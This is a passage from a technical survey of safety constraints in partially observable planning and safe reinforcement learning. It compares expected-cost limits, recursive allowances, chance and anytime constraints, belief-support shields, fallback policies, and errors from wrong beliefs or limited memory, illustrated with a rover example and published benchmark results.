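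This gives even a designer who cares mainly about reward a reason to plan with the interim standard, if the agent is going to replan anyway. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, similarly object that planners that apply a constraint only at the start plan for future behaviour that differs from what the robot will actually do. But an agent could also avoid the inconsistency by sticking to its original plan, or by replanning with the modified limit of 8. Consistency alone therefore doesn't justify the interim standard, which also requires the claim that a warning should never increase the harm an agent may risk.

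### A running total of expected cost

Ho and colleagues turn this claim into a constraint. In their recursively constrained POMDP, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the limit at every history the policy can reach. Leaving out discounting, this is

W(hₜ) + V(hₜ) ≤ ĉ

where W(hₜ) adds up the belief costs of the actions taken so far, and V(hₜ) is the expected cost of following the policy from history hₜ onwards. Moving W to the other side gives V(hₜ) ≤ d(hₜ), where d(hₜ) = ĉ − W(hₜ) is the remaining allowance. It starts at the full limit and falls with each action:

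d(h₀) = ĉ and d(hₜ₊₁) = d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)

If a rover with a limit of 5 drives over a stretch with a belief cost of 2, it has an allowance of 3 for the rest of the run. Unlike the modified limit of Chong and colleagues, this allowance depends only on the agent's own history, not on costs in branches it did not enter. After a rocky reading the rover still has its full allowance of 5, so it cannot enter tunnel A, which has an expected cost of 8.

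The running total uses the agent's belief at the time of each action, and later evidence doesn't change the total. Suppose the stretch with a belief cost of 2 turns out to be rocky and the wheels break. The true cost is 10, twice the limit, but the running total is still 2, so the rover may take a further risk with an expected cost of 3. Ho and colleagues accept true-state violations caused by the agent's uncertainty. An operator who wanted the rover to stop after real damage would need another rule.

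The recursive constraint also removes the advantage of tossing a coin. If the rover tosses its coin after a rocky reading, its expected cost before the toss is 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is within the limit. However, a history includes the agent's actions, so the constraint applies again after the rover enters tunnel A. Its allowance is then 5 − 8 = −3, which the rover cannot meet because costs are never negative.

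In general, each action a randomised policy might choose has to meet the constraint on its own. The policy's expected reward is an average over those actions, so at least one of them does as well as the average, and the agent can take that one. Ho and colleagues repeat this step at every history to prove that if any policy meets the constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal.

Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining allowance together as its state. The planner can then solve the problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from later decisions. Ho and colleagues used this to build ARCS, an algorithm that searches a tree of histories and discards any branch whose lowest possible expected cost exceeds its allowance. ARCS may never finish, because checking that a policy stays within its allowance forever can require an infinitely deep search.

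The constraint can also be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half of all runs lead to a fraction of 0.2 whatever the agent does, so no policy keeps the expected fraction within 0.125 at every point. A rover would have the same problem if its readings might show that both tunnels were probably rocky. The constraint covers every history that the policy can reach, so even a small chance of such a reading can rule out the whole trip.

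### What the benchmarks count

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that finds nearly optimal policies under the ex-ante limit. Each pair of numbers in the table gives CGCP first and ARCS second, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. RockSample is a standard test problem, used here in three sizes.

| Problem | Limit | Violation rate | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
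| Counterexample | 5 | 0.51 → 0.00 | 12.00 → 10.00 | 5.19 → 5.00 |
| C-Tiger | 3 | 0.75 → 0.00 | −1.69 → −5.75 | 3.00 → 2.98 |
| RockSample, small | 1 | 0.51 → 0.00 | 10.43 → 6.52 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 1 | 0.41 → 0.00 | 11.98 → 11.77 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| RockSample, large | 1 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 10.78 → 6.61 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.61 → 1.03 | 1.01 → 0.44 |

A run counts as a violation if the remaining allowance became negative at any point. The violation rate therefore measures how often the agent took on more expected cost than the constraint allows, given its beliefs, and not damage in the true states. In the counterexample, an expected cost of 8 out of a possible 10 means that about a fifth of the violating runs end without damage. About a fifth of CGCP's other runs end with damage, and the table counts them as satisfying the constraint.

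Average costs hardly change except on Tunnels. In the counterexample, CGCP's policy incurs a cost of 10 in about half of the runs, while ARCS takes the detour and incurs a cost of 5 in all of them. The interim standard lowers the reward there by 2 units and leaves the average cost almost the same. Its benefit is that the agent never knowingly takes on an expected cost of 8, but a fleet owner who pays for total damage might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the lost reward.

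Results from Tunnels, a larger version of the cave, better support the interim standard. The most rewarding of its three tunnels is usually rocky. After observing rocks, the agent still took that tunnel 51% of the time under CGCP, but never under ARCS. ARCS reduced the average cost by more than half and the reward by about a third.

On C-Tiger the reward fell by about 4 points. The agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and it incurs a cost of 1 each time it listens at the doors. Violations on this problem therefore mean too much listening, not injuries. ARCS itself may also account for part of the loss. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, effectively removing it, ARCS reached a reward of only −1.4 in five minutes, while CGCP reached 1.90. On the small RockSample problem the two algorithms tied without an effective limit, so the loss there more likely comes from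 the constraint.

Replanning with the ex-ante constraint did not reliably prevent violations. When CGCP replanned at every step, its violation rate fell on five of the six problems, but it reached zero only on the counterexample and was still 0.31 on Tunnels. On the small RockSample problem, the rate rose to 0.78 and the average reward dropped to 1.68. Replanning can lead an agent to a position where every remaining option exceeds its allowance. To avoid this, the agent has to account for later tests when it makes earlier choices.

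### Constraints on sequences of beliefs

Chance constraints have the same weakness as limits on average cost. The rover that follows its sensor passes at 10% overall but faces a 20% risk after a clear reading, so one clear reading would not be enough if the limit applied after every observation. A second clear reading, with an independent chance of error, would reduce the probability of rocks to

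0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 6%

and the rover could go in. An interim limit can therefore give an agent a reason to collect more evidence, although it can also reward an agent for not looking.

In their 2022 paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a constraint on the whole sequence of beliefs that an agent passes through:

P( φ(bₜ) ≥ δ at every step t ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here φ(b) measures how safe a belief is, for instance by the probability it gives to safe states. The designer chooses δ, the minimum safety required of each belief, and ε, the maximum allowed probability that a sequence contains a belief below that minimum. If δ is 0.8 and ε is 0, the rover may enter tunnel A after a clear reading but not after a rocky one. If ε is 0.5, "always A" passes again, because only half of its runs contain an unsafe belief. The constraint is fully interim only when ε is 0, and a larger ε again lets safer branches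 partly offset less safe ones.

The measure φ doesn't have to be a probability. Zhitnikov and Indelman also suggest the conditional value at risk of the distance by which a robot strays into an obstacle. This measure distinguishes a belief in which the robot might scrape a wall from one in which it might drive straight into the wall, even if a collision is equally likely in both.

The constraint also simplifies planning. When ε is 0, the planner can reject an action as soon as it finds one unsafe belief. The remaining actions satisfy the constraint for the observations the planner has sampled, without the further check that RAO* requires.

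Zhitnikov and Indelman tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They ran 50 trials of 21 decisions each and counted actual collisions, so their results are more informative about harm than the violation rates of Ho and colleagues. With δ at 0.9 and planning only one step ahead, the robot collided in 2 trials under the belief constraint and in 19 under a chance constraint. Its average reward was somewhat lower under the belief constraint, at −192 compared with −176. When the planners looked two steps ahead, the difference in collisions nearly disappeared, with 5 under the belief constraint and 7 under a fast version of the chance-constrained planner. With δ at 0.8, there were 7 under the belief constraint and 5 under the chance-constrained planner.

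The likely reason is that the planners enforced the chance constraint from every belief at which the robot still had to act. When planning one step ahead, the only such belief is the starting one, so the constraint averaged the risk over all the observations that might follow. With two steps, the constraint also applied after the first observation. Most of the advantage in the one-step test therefore seems to come from checking the risk after an observation, which a chance constraint can also do.

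The belief constraint applies to each belief separately, so it does not become stricter as the planner looks further ahead, but it also does not limit the total risk over a long task. An agent that is 99% safe at every step satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.99 on a task of any length, even when its small risks add up to a likely failure.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) extend the method to a planner that someone can stop at any time. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, deletes an action when it leads to an unsafe belief, and removes that action's contribution from its estimates for earlier choices. The tree then contains only actions that have passed the test so far. But a small tree covers few observations, so an action may pass because the planner has not yet sampled the observation that would rule it out.

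To reduce this problem, the planner also tests the belief after each action but before the next observation. The safety probability of this belief is the average over all the observations that could follow, so if it is below δ, at least one of them must lead to an unsafe belief. The planner still has to run both tests, because the average can be at least δ even when some observations lead to unsafe beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman state that a "dangerous" action is one that the agent believes to be dangerous, whatever the true state.

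### A separate price for each history

The Lagrangian method uses one penalty for harm throughout a plan. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can cause a planner to miss the best plan when it has time to explore only some of the possible futures. In the paper's small example, the best plan within the limit takes a risky-looking first action and then a careful second one. The planner explores only cautious plans with low rewards if the penalty is high, and goes straight for a high reward that breaks the limit if the penalty is low. It misses the best plan in both cases because that plan requires a different tolerance for risk at each step.

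Stocco and colleagues therefore give each history h its own multiplier λ(h). A new history starts with the multiplier of the one before it, and the planner then adjusts it with a local version of the usual rule:

new λ(h) = max(0, λ(h) + α × (expected cost from h − remaining allowance))

where α is the step size. The remaining allowance falls along each path as it does for Ho and colleagues, and Stocco and colleagues point out that their method could also plan under the recursive constraint. With local multipliers, the planner no longer has a common exchange rate between reward and harm.

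Stocco and colleagues measured the share of runs that had exceeded the cost limit by the end. On their version of the tiger problem, this share fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In LightDark, where an agent must work out its position before it heads for a goal, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little change in reward. Both results come from 100 runs per method. On a carbon storage problem in which any leak breaks the limit, the share rose from 80% to 90%, but with ten runs per method the difference is one run. They acknowledge that their planner offers no safety guarantee if it stops early.

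### Setting a risk threshold for each action

All of these planners need a model to compute beliefs, and updating those beliefs can be slow. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the belief with a summary of recent observations and actions. A learned model uses this summary to predict how likely each available action is to cause a safety violation in the near future. The controller considers only actions whose predicted risk is at most a fixed threshold, which is 0.25 in the glucose experiments described below. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even though that risk exceeds the threshold.

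The predicted risk also affects how the controller ranks the actions that qualify. It keeps several estimates of each action's long-term value and combines the highest, Q⁺, with the lowest, Q⁻:

value = (1 − risk) × Q⁺ + risk × Q⁻

A low-risk action gets a score close to the optimistic estimate, and a riskier one gets a score closer to the pessimistic estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated patients with diabetes. It chose insulin doses every three minutes without knowing about meals in advance. Over 14 days, ten virtual adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 74.4% under a planner that maintained beliefs. Ten virtual adolescents spent 71.6% of the time in range, compared with 56.9% under the planner. The adult simulations took 144 seconds with the controller and 1,351 with the planner.

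The results for low blood glucose, which too much insulin can cause, are less favourable. The adults spent 4.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.6% under the belief-based planner and 1.9% under two learned controllers designed for safety. Those two controllers left patients with high glucose for longer, so which approach is better depends on how one weighs the two harms.

The researchers also tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks. Compared with a standard learning method without safety constraints, it reduced the average safety cost from 109.87 to 36.93 on the first task and from 278.48 to 106.47 on the second. It also reduced the average reward, from 11.37 to 5.39 on the first task and from 25.15 to 10.86 on the second. Some of the more cautious methods had even lower safety costs but earned less reward, and on the first task some earned almost none.

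Liu and colleagues then checked the glucose predictions by comparing the predicted risk with a risk score computed afterwards from the actual glucose response. The two fell on the same side of the threshold in 98% of steps. Both used the controller's own risk formula, so the agreement does not independently confirm that the formula measures medical danger. The predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.6% of steps. If that figure refers to the doses the controller chose, then no available dose met the threshold in those steps, and the controller was relying on its fallback.

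## Requiring that no run ever violates the constraint

Under an interim limit of 5, one in five rovers that enter tunnel A after a clear reading still loses its wheels. An operator who cannot accept this loss needs a guarantee that no run will exceed the limit.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this requirement from the viewpoint of whoever is harmed. A policy that is safe on average, or probably safe, does not help an agent that comes to harm, and a car that runs out of fuel stops even if its expected consumption was within the limit. The owner of a fleet of rovers can make up for damage to one with the others, but a patient who dies of an insulin overdose gains nothing from other patients getting the right dose.

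The standard also requires less knowledge. A designer needs to know only whether the sensor can ever miss rocks to check that no run can end in damage, whereas checking a 10% chance constraint requires knowing how often the sensor misses them.

Absolute limits are also easier to combine. An agent can take two actions if neither carries any risk, but two independent risks of 8% add up to more than 15%, so a 10% limit permits either action alone but not both. A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. If no risk is allowed, it can permit every safe action and still guarantee safety, whatever the agent picks. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields cannot keep both of these strong guarantees once some risk is acceptable, even for agents that see the true state.

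### Limits on every run

A sample-path constraint, which Haviv proposed as a remedy for inconsistent plans, usually limits a long-run average. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) requires the average cost per step of an endless run to stay below a limit with probability 1. In some classes of problem this is equivalent to the more common limit on the expected average, but in many others the two constraints allow different policies. Chong and colleagues point out that a policy satisfies a sample-path constraint at a given state only if it also satisfies it at every state reachable from there, so the winner in their lottery example can no longer squander the prize.

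No finite amount of harm changes a long-run average. A rover that wrecks ten sets of wheels in its first week and none afterwards has a long-run average cost of zero.

McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint is stricter. With cₜ as the cost at step t and B as the budget, it requires

P( c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B at every step k ) = 1

The words "at every step" matter when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. Suppose a car with a full 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach the next station, where it would add 30. Its total cost at the end would be 30 litres, within the budget of 50, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

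To use its budget well, the agent has to remember how much of it has been used, so McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state. Working forwards from the start, they permit an action only if every cost it might incur keeps the total within B. An ordinary planner can then solve the enlarged problem. The calculation can still be very slow, because choosing which costs to incur under a fixed budget includes the knapsack problem, which has no known fast solution. With two budgets, finding any policy that respects both can be just as hard.

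The best achievable reward can also change abruptly with the budget. In the cave, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.99 rules out "always A" and leaves only tunnel B. Under the ex-ante standard, a small cut in the budget reduces the reward only slightly because the planner can adjust the odds of a coin toss.

The running total is similar to the allowance Ho and colleagues use, but it adds up actual costs instead of expected ones. McMahan and Zhu assume that the agent sees its state and each cost as it occurs. A rover that cannot tell whether it has damaged its wheels would have to assume the highest total that fits its observations.

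A reach-avoid guarantee needs no running total. The designer specifies bad states, which the agent must enter with probability 0, and goal states, one of which it must eventually reach with probability 1. Without the goal, an agent could often satisfy the requirement by never moving. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, note that reaching the goal "almost surely" still allows endless runs that never reach it, as long as their total probability is 0. For example, a robot that keeps trying a door that opens half the time could fail forever, but the probability of this is 0. In a model with finitely many states, however, entering bad states with probability 0 means that no possible run enters one, because a violation happens after finitely many steps and any finite sequence of possible events has a probability above zero.

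| Guarantee | What must hold with probability 1 | What the agent sees in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-path | The long-run average cost stays below the limit | The true state |
| Anytime | The running total stays within the budget at every step | The true state and every cost |
| Reach-avoid | The run never enters a bad state and eventually reaches a goal | Observations only |

### Shielding with belief supports

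Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, enforce reach-avoid guarantees with a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states that remain possible. After action a and observation o, the old support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(s′, a, o) > 0 }

A state is in the support if it could have produced the observation and the agent could have reached it from a state that was possible before.

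Before the agent starts, the designer computes the winning supports, from which some way of acting keeps every possible state safe. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the designer first discards every support that contains one. The designer then discards every support from which each available action could lead to a discarded support, and repeats this step until there are no more to discard. If there is also a goal, the remaining supports must offer a way to reach it with probability 1.

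During the run, the shield permits an action only if the agent will still have a winning support whatever it observes next. The agent may choose among the permitted actions by any method. The exact probabilities don't matter because, as Junges and colleagues explain, if one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support.

For the rover, the possible states at the cave mouth are "A is rocky" and "A is clear". A clear reading doesn't eliminate the rocky state, because the sensor misses rocks 20% of the time, and a rocky reading doesn't eliminate the clear state. The support is therefore the same after either reading. Entering A from this support could damage the wheels, so the shield blocks A and permits B in both cases. It would still block A after ten clear readings with independent errors, when the probability of rocks is below one in a million.

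A different sensor could help even if it were less accurate overall. Suppose it never misses rocks but returns "rocky" in 90% of clear tunnels. A clear reading would then prove that A is safe, and the rover could enter it in 5% of runs. The rover could never enter A using a sensor that is right 99.99% of the time but can err in both directions.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on learning agents in six simulated tasks. One learning method violated the constraint in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. The shield also sped up learning, because the agent spent less time crashing. These results show that the method works when the shield's model correctly lists what can happen in the simulation.

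### Larger problems in smaller pieces

A model with 50 states has about 10¹⁵ possible supports, although the agent may be able to reach only a small share of them. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, note that finding policies for POMDPs is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. An algorithm does exist for reach-avoid guarantees with certainty, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues speed up the search by working backwards from the goal and adding supports from which they can quickly find a simple safe policy. This may miss some winning supports, which makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe.

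In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) instead divide the problem into pieces, for example by cutting a maze into quadrants. They compute a shield for each piece, including the states just across its border, and permit an action only if every piece's shield permits it. Together the pieces must cover every state and every possible starting point. The table gives the time taken to compute the shields for some of their test problems, with a cut-off of about 28 hours.

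| Problem | States in the full model | Single shield | Compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of problem they can handle, but the sizes they list support a smaller claim. The largest problem with a compositional shield and a stated size has 49,235 states, less than five times the 10,368 states of the largest problem with a single shield. (They give no total for the largest Evade problem.) The time needed also depends on more than the number of states. In Obstacle, an agent in a maze observes only whether it is at a trap, at the exit or at neither, and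 a single shield for 257 states took four times as long as one for 10,368 states in Evade, probably because such uninformative observations leave many more supports to check.

Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, agents succeeded in 75% of runs with compositional shields, 90% with a single shield, and 25% with no shield. After training, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs, and unshielded agents succeeded in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which averaged over six tasks instead of four, so they may not come from new experiments.

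All of these shields need a finite list of states. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (McMillan and Dillig, 2026) extends guaranteed safety to problems with infinitely many states and actions. The method first learns what the agent needs to remember and then solves an ordinary safety problem over those memories.

### The best average above a guaranteed minimum

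Many policies may satisfy an absolute guarantee, and a designer will usually want the most rewarding one. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose payoff meets a chosen minimum in every run.

In their example, a robot mines ore worth 100, and each step of delay halves the value. The ore is a common type with probability 0.9 and a rare type otherwise. Each type has its own mining mode, which mines that type in one step but fails catastrophically on the other. A safe mode works 60% of the time and does no harm when it fails. The robot can also spend a step sensing the type with certainty.

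| Policy | Expected payoff | Lowest payoff in any run |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the common type | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode twice, then sense | 37 | 6.25 |
| Sense first | 25 | 25 |

With a floor of 5, the middle policy is the best. It earns 50 if the first attempt works, 25 if only the second does, and 6.25 if the robot has to sense after two failures, so its expected payoff is

0.6 × 50 + 0.24 × 25 + 0.16 × 6.25 = 37

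To enforce the floor, Chatterjee and colleagues compute the payoff the robot could guarantee from each support if an adversary chose every random outcome. They permit an action only if this guaranteed payoff, added to what the robot has already earned, reaches the floor. The planner then uses probabilities to choose among the permitted actions. Imprecise beliefs may lower the average payoff, but they cannot push the payoff of any run below the floor as long as the supports are right.

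The exact calculation assumes that the agent can work out each payoff from what it observes. A rover that might not notice damage to its wheels can't always do this. It could still use a lower bound on the payoff it can guarantee, which would preserve the floor but might rule out some safe actions.

In simulations, the guarantee lowered the average payoff by varying amounts. On RockSample, the average was about 15.7 with floors up to 6 and fell to 11.3 with floors above 6.5, a drop of 28%. In a task where a robot moves through hallways with traps, raising the floor from 0 to 5,150 reduced the average by 14%, from about 7,137 to 6,161.

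### When the shield blocks every action

Carr and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. Adding a goal partly solves this problem because the shield then keeps the agent out of dead ends, but this works only if a winning support exists at the start.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) show how often this condition fails by testing support shields on four problems in which the agent's sensors can misread the true state. On TaxiNet, where an aircraft follows a runway using a camera, the shield found no winning support. On their version of Obstacle, 98–99% of runs reached a point where the shield blocked every action. On Refuel, there were too many supports to compute a shield. The method did well only on CartPole, a balancing task in which a single observation nearly identifies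 the state.

Scarbro and Mangal attribute the poor results to lost probability information, since a support does not distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001. Their alternative shield permits an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief that fits the sensor data. With the strictest version of this shield, in the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of TaxiNet runs failed and 21.5% got stuck, so about half finished safely. On Obstacle, 6% failed and 80% got stuck. A 95% threshold at each step guarantees only a 36% chance of safety over the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run, whereas an absolute guarantee does not weaken as the number of steps grows.

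Defenders of the absolute standard can give the agent a fallback for when the shield blocks every other action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that the robot first try to stop safely, then back up to where it last had a permitted action, then search for a new plan, and finally ask a human to take over. The paper also recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often the robot uses these fallbacks, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful.

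Stopping is not always a safe fallback, for example when a car is on a level crossing. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) checks several fallbacks, such as braking and swerving to either side, and counts a state as safe if at least one of them is safe from that state. This helps less under partial observability. If braking is safe only in one possible state and swerving only in the other, an agent that cannot tell which state it is in has no fallback that is safe in both.

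The agent may then need to give up a move or some reward to get more information, which helps only if it can rule out some states. In Evade, an agent tries to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot, and it can scan the whole area instead of moving. Carr and colleagues (2022) describe a run in which the shield blocks two of the agent's moves and the agent scans, which rules out some of the robot's possible positions. The mining robot likewise gives up half the value of its ore for one step of sensing.

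### Remote possibilities and irreversible harm

Even when the shield leaves the agent something to do, it may make the agent give up a large reward to avoid a tiny risk. In Evade, the shield blocks some moves that would very rarely lead to a collision. Unshielded agents that made these moves rarely collided, and they earned almost as much reward as shielded ones. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu note that an agent may accept a small risk to avoid a detour that would greatly reduce its reward. People also accept a small risk when they drive, and a rule against any possible crash would forbid driving.

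One reply is to apply the absolute standard only to irreversible harm. Wachi and colleagues explain that conventional reinforcement learning assumes an agent can get from any state to any other, an assumption that fails when the agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. They cite a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. Similarly, a rover could have an absolute ban on driving into a pit and a limit on the expected damage from scratching its wheels.

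Carr and colleagues (2022) suggest removing the shield after the early stages of training if bad states are unfortunate but not critical. When they switched it off suddenly, agents had 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out, agents had 27 during training and 5 afterwards, compared with none under a permanent shield.

Applying the standard only to irreversible harm makes it practical in more cases, but many ordinary actions carry a remote chance of death. Banning every action that could kill someone would rule out driving, just as banning every action that could cause a crash would.

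### Hazards outside the model

An absolute guarantee covers only the events that the model treats as possible. The rover's shield permits tunnel B because the model gives rocks there a probability of zero. If that is wrong, the shield offers no protection and makes matters worse by sending every rover through B. An observation that the model rules out might reveal the error, because it would leave the updated support empty, but the wheels may already be broken by then.

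Zeros can also come from limited testing. Suppose engineers place the sensor in front of 100 rocky tunnels and it detects the rocks every time. If they conclude that it never misses, the shield will treat one clear reading as proof and let the rover into A. But a 95% confidence interval of the kind Scarbro and Mangal use would still include miss rates of up to 3.6%.

Carr and colleagues (2022) prove that a shield designed only to avoid bad states remains valid if the model includes events that cannot happen, as long as it leaves out none that can. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must include exactly the events that can happen, since the agent might otherwise rely on a route that doesn't exist. Errors in the probabilities of the included events do not affect either result.

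When the only requirement is to avoid bad states, a cautious designer could therefore add every conceivable hazard to the model. But each addition makes the shield more restrictive, and if the model allowed for rocks in tunnel B, the rover would have no way through the cave. To let it through, the designer must treat some remote possibilities as impossible, which means accepting a level of risk that does not appear in the guarantee.

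## When the agent's belief is wrong or conveniently uninformed

A shield that only avoids bad states still works when its probabilities are wrong, as long as its model includes every hazard. The ex-ante and interim standards use those probabilities to calculate expected harm, so an agent with a wrong belief can meet either standard and still repeatedly cause more harm than the limit allows.

A belief can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the rover's terrain sensor was right 80% of the time in tests before launch, but dust has since reduced its accuracy to 60% and nobody has noticed. A programming error also makes the rover treat its readings as 95% reliable. After a clear reading, each of these three figures gives a different belief about tunnel A.

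| Belief | Assumed accuracy of the sensor | Probability of rocks | Expected cost of tunnel A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Supported | 80% | 0.20 | 2 |
| Correct | 60% | 0.40 | 4 |

The held belief is the one the agent acts on. The supported belief is the one justified by the available evidence, including the sensor's test results. The correct belief is the one Bayes' rule gives for the same reading and a correct model of the sensor. Even the correct belief may leave uncertainty about whether the tunnel is rocky or clear.

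With a limit of 1, the rover passes the interim test only if the test uses the held belief. With a limit of 3, it also passes on the supported belief but fails on the correct one. The difference between 0.05 and 0.20 comes from faulty reasoning about information that was already available. An AI agent that explains away signs that it has left its test environment makes the same kind of mistake. Better reasoning could not have closed the gap between 0.20 and 0.40, because only new tests of the sensor would reveal it. The correct belief ties the limit to actual harm, but designers can't know it, so they have to use the supported belief and leave a margin for its errors.

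### How much a wrong belief can hide

A correct belief guarantees that average belief cost equals average true cost, but with a wrong belief the two can differ. If the agent holds belief b̂ and the correct belief is b, the expected cost of an action is wrong by

Σₛ (b(s) − b̂(s)) C(s, a)

The size of this error is at most D × (highest cost − lowest cost), where D is the total variation distance between the two beliefs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences |b(s) − b̂(s)|, which equals the amount of probability that must be moved between states to turn one belief into the other. Moving probability between states changes the expected cost by at most the amount moved times the range of costs. For the rover, D is 0.35 and the range is 10, so the error is at most 3.5, which is the difference between 4 and 0.5 in the table. If the worst state had a cost of a million, a distance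 of 0.001 could lead the agent to underestimate the expected cost by 1,000.

With the worn sensor but no programming error, the rover still believes that it meets rocks in 20% of the tunnels it enters after a clear reading, so its average belief cost under "A only after a clear reading" is 1. But a sensor with 60% accuracy misses the rocks in 20 of every 50 rocky tunnels, so the average true cost is 2. A policy that appears to satisfy a 10% chance constraint therefore causes damage in 20% of runs.

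### Forgetting old observations

A belief can also be wrong because the agent has too little memory. The agents that Zaccaria and colleagues study keep only their latest observation and the l actions and observations before it. They compute their belief as if the run had begun at the start of this window. Suppose a rover with l = 0 gets two rocky readings and then a clear one. From the last reading alone, it believes that tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.2, which gives an expected cost of 2. All three readings would give a probability of 0.8 and an expected cost of 8. With a limit of 5, the rover passes the interim test only because it has not kept the first two readings.

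To limit the error from forgetting, Zaccaria and colleagues assume filter stability, where the filter is the rule that updates the agent's belief. If the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation after any two histories, the distance between the two beliefs must shrink to at most (1 − κ) times its previous value, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, each step at least halves the distance. An agent that remembers only the last l steps therefore holds a belief within (1 − κ)ˡ of the one based on its full history.

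The cave doesn't satisfy this assumption. Suppose one rover has had one rocky reading and another has had two, so their beliefs in rocks are 0.80 and 0.94. If each then gets a clear reading, the beliefs become 0.50 and 0.80, and the gap between them grows from 0.14 to 0.30. Rocks don't move, so an old warning about them never goes out of date. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for filter stability, which holds when the true state mixes strongly enough relative to how informative the observations are. This condition won't hold for a fixed hazard such as a pit in the floor, though it may hold for a moving one.

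Under filter stability, and with costs between 0 and 1 per step, the agent's expected total cost in its own model differs from the true expected total by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. The factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ) appears twice because the agent can misjudge its situation at every step, and each time it may also mispredict the costs of all later steps. The table gives the bound for γ = 0.9.

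| κ | l = 4 | l = 10 | l = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.9 | 21.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |

With this discount factor, the total cost cannot exceed 10, so a bound above 10 is useless. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the one-step error by twice the distance between beliefs. Using the tighter bound given earlier throughout their proof would halve every number in the table.

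A designer who knows κ can restore the guarantee by planning with a limit of ĉ − δ(l) instead of ĉ. A policy that meets the tighter limit in the agent's model has a true expected cost of at most ĉ. The proof bounds the error from every history, so the same margin would also work for an interim limit on expected future cost. The tighter limit reduces the reward, but this loss shrinks to zero as the memory gets longer, provided some policy stays strictly within the original limit.

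Zaccaria and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent cannot see its position and receives one of five noisy observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". It earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on expected total cost is 0.692.

| Steps remembered (l) | Average reward | Average true cost | Excess over the limit |
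|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 | 0.24 |

More memory made the agent safer and more successful, but even with four steps of memory it exceeded the limit by about a third. A planner with the full belief did better on both counts, earning a reward of 3.43 at a cost of 0.68. Forgetting may not account for all the excess, because the figures average over every policy the algorithm produced during 10,000 rounds of learning, including the early ones. The proven guarantees also apply to this average, not to the final policy.

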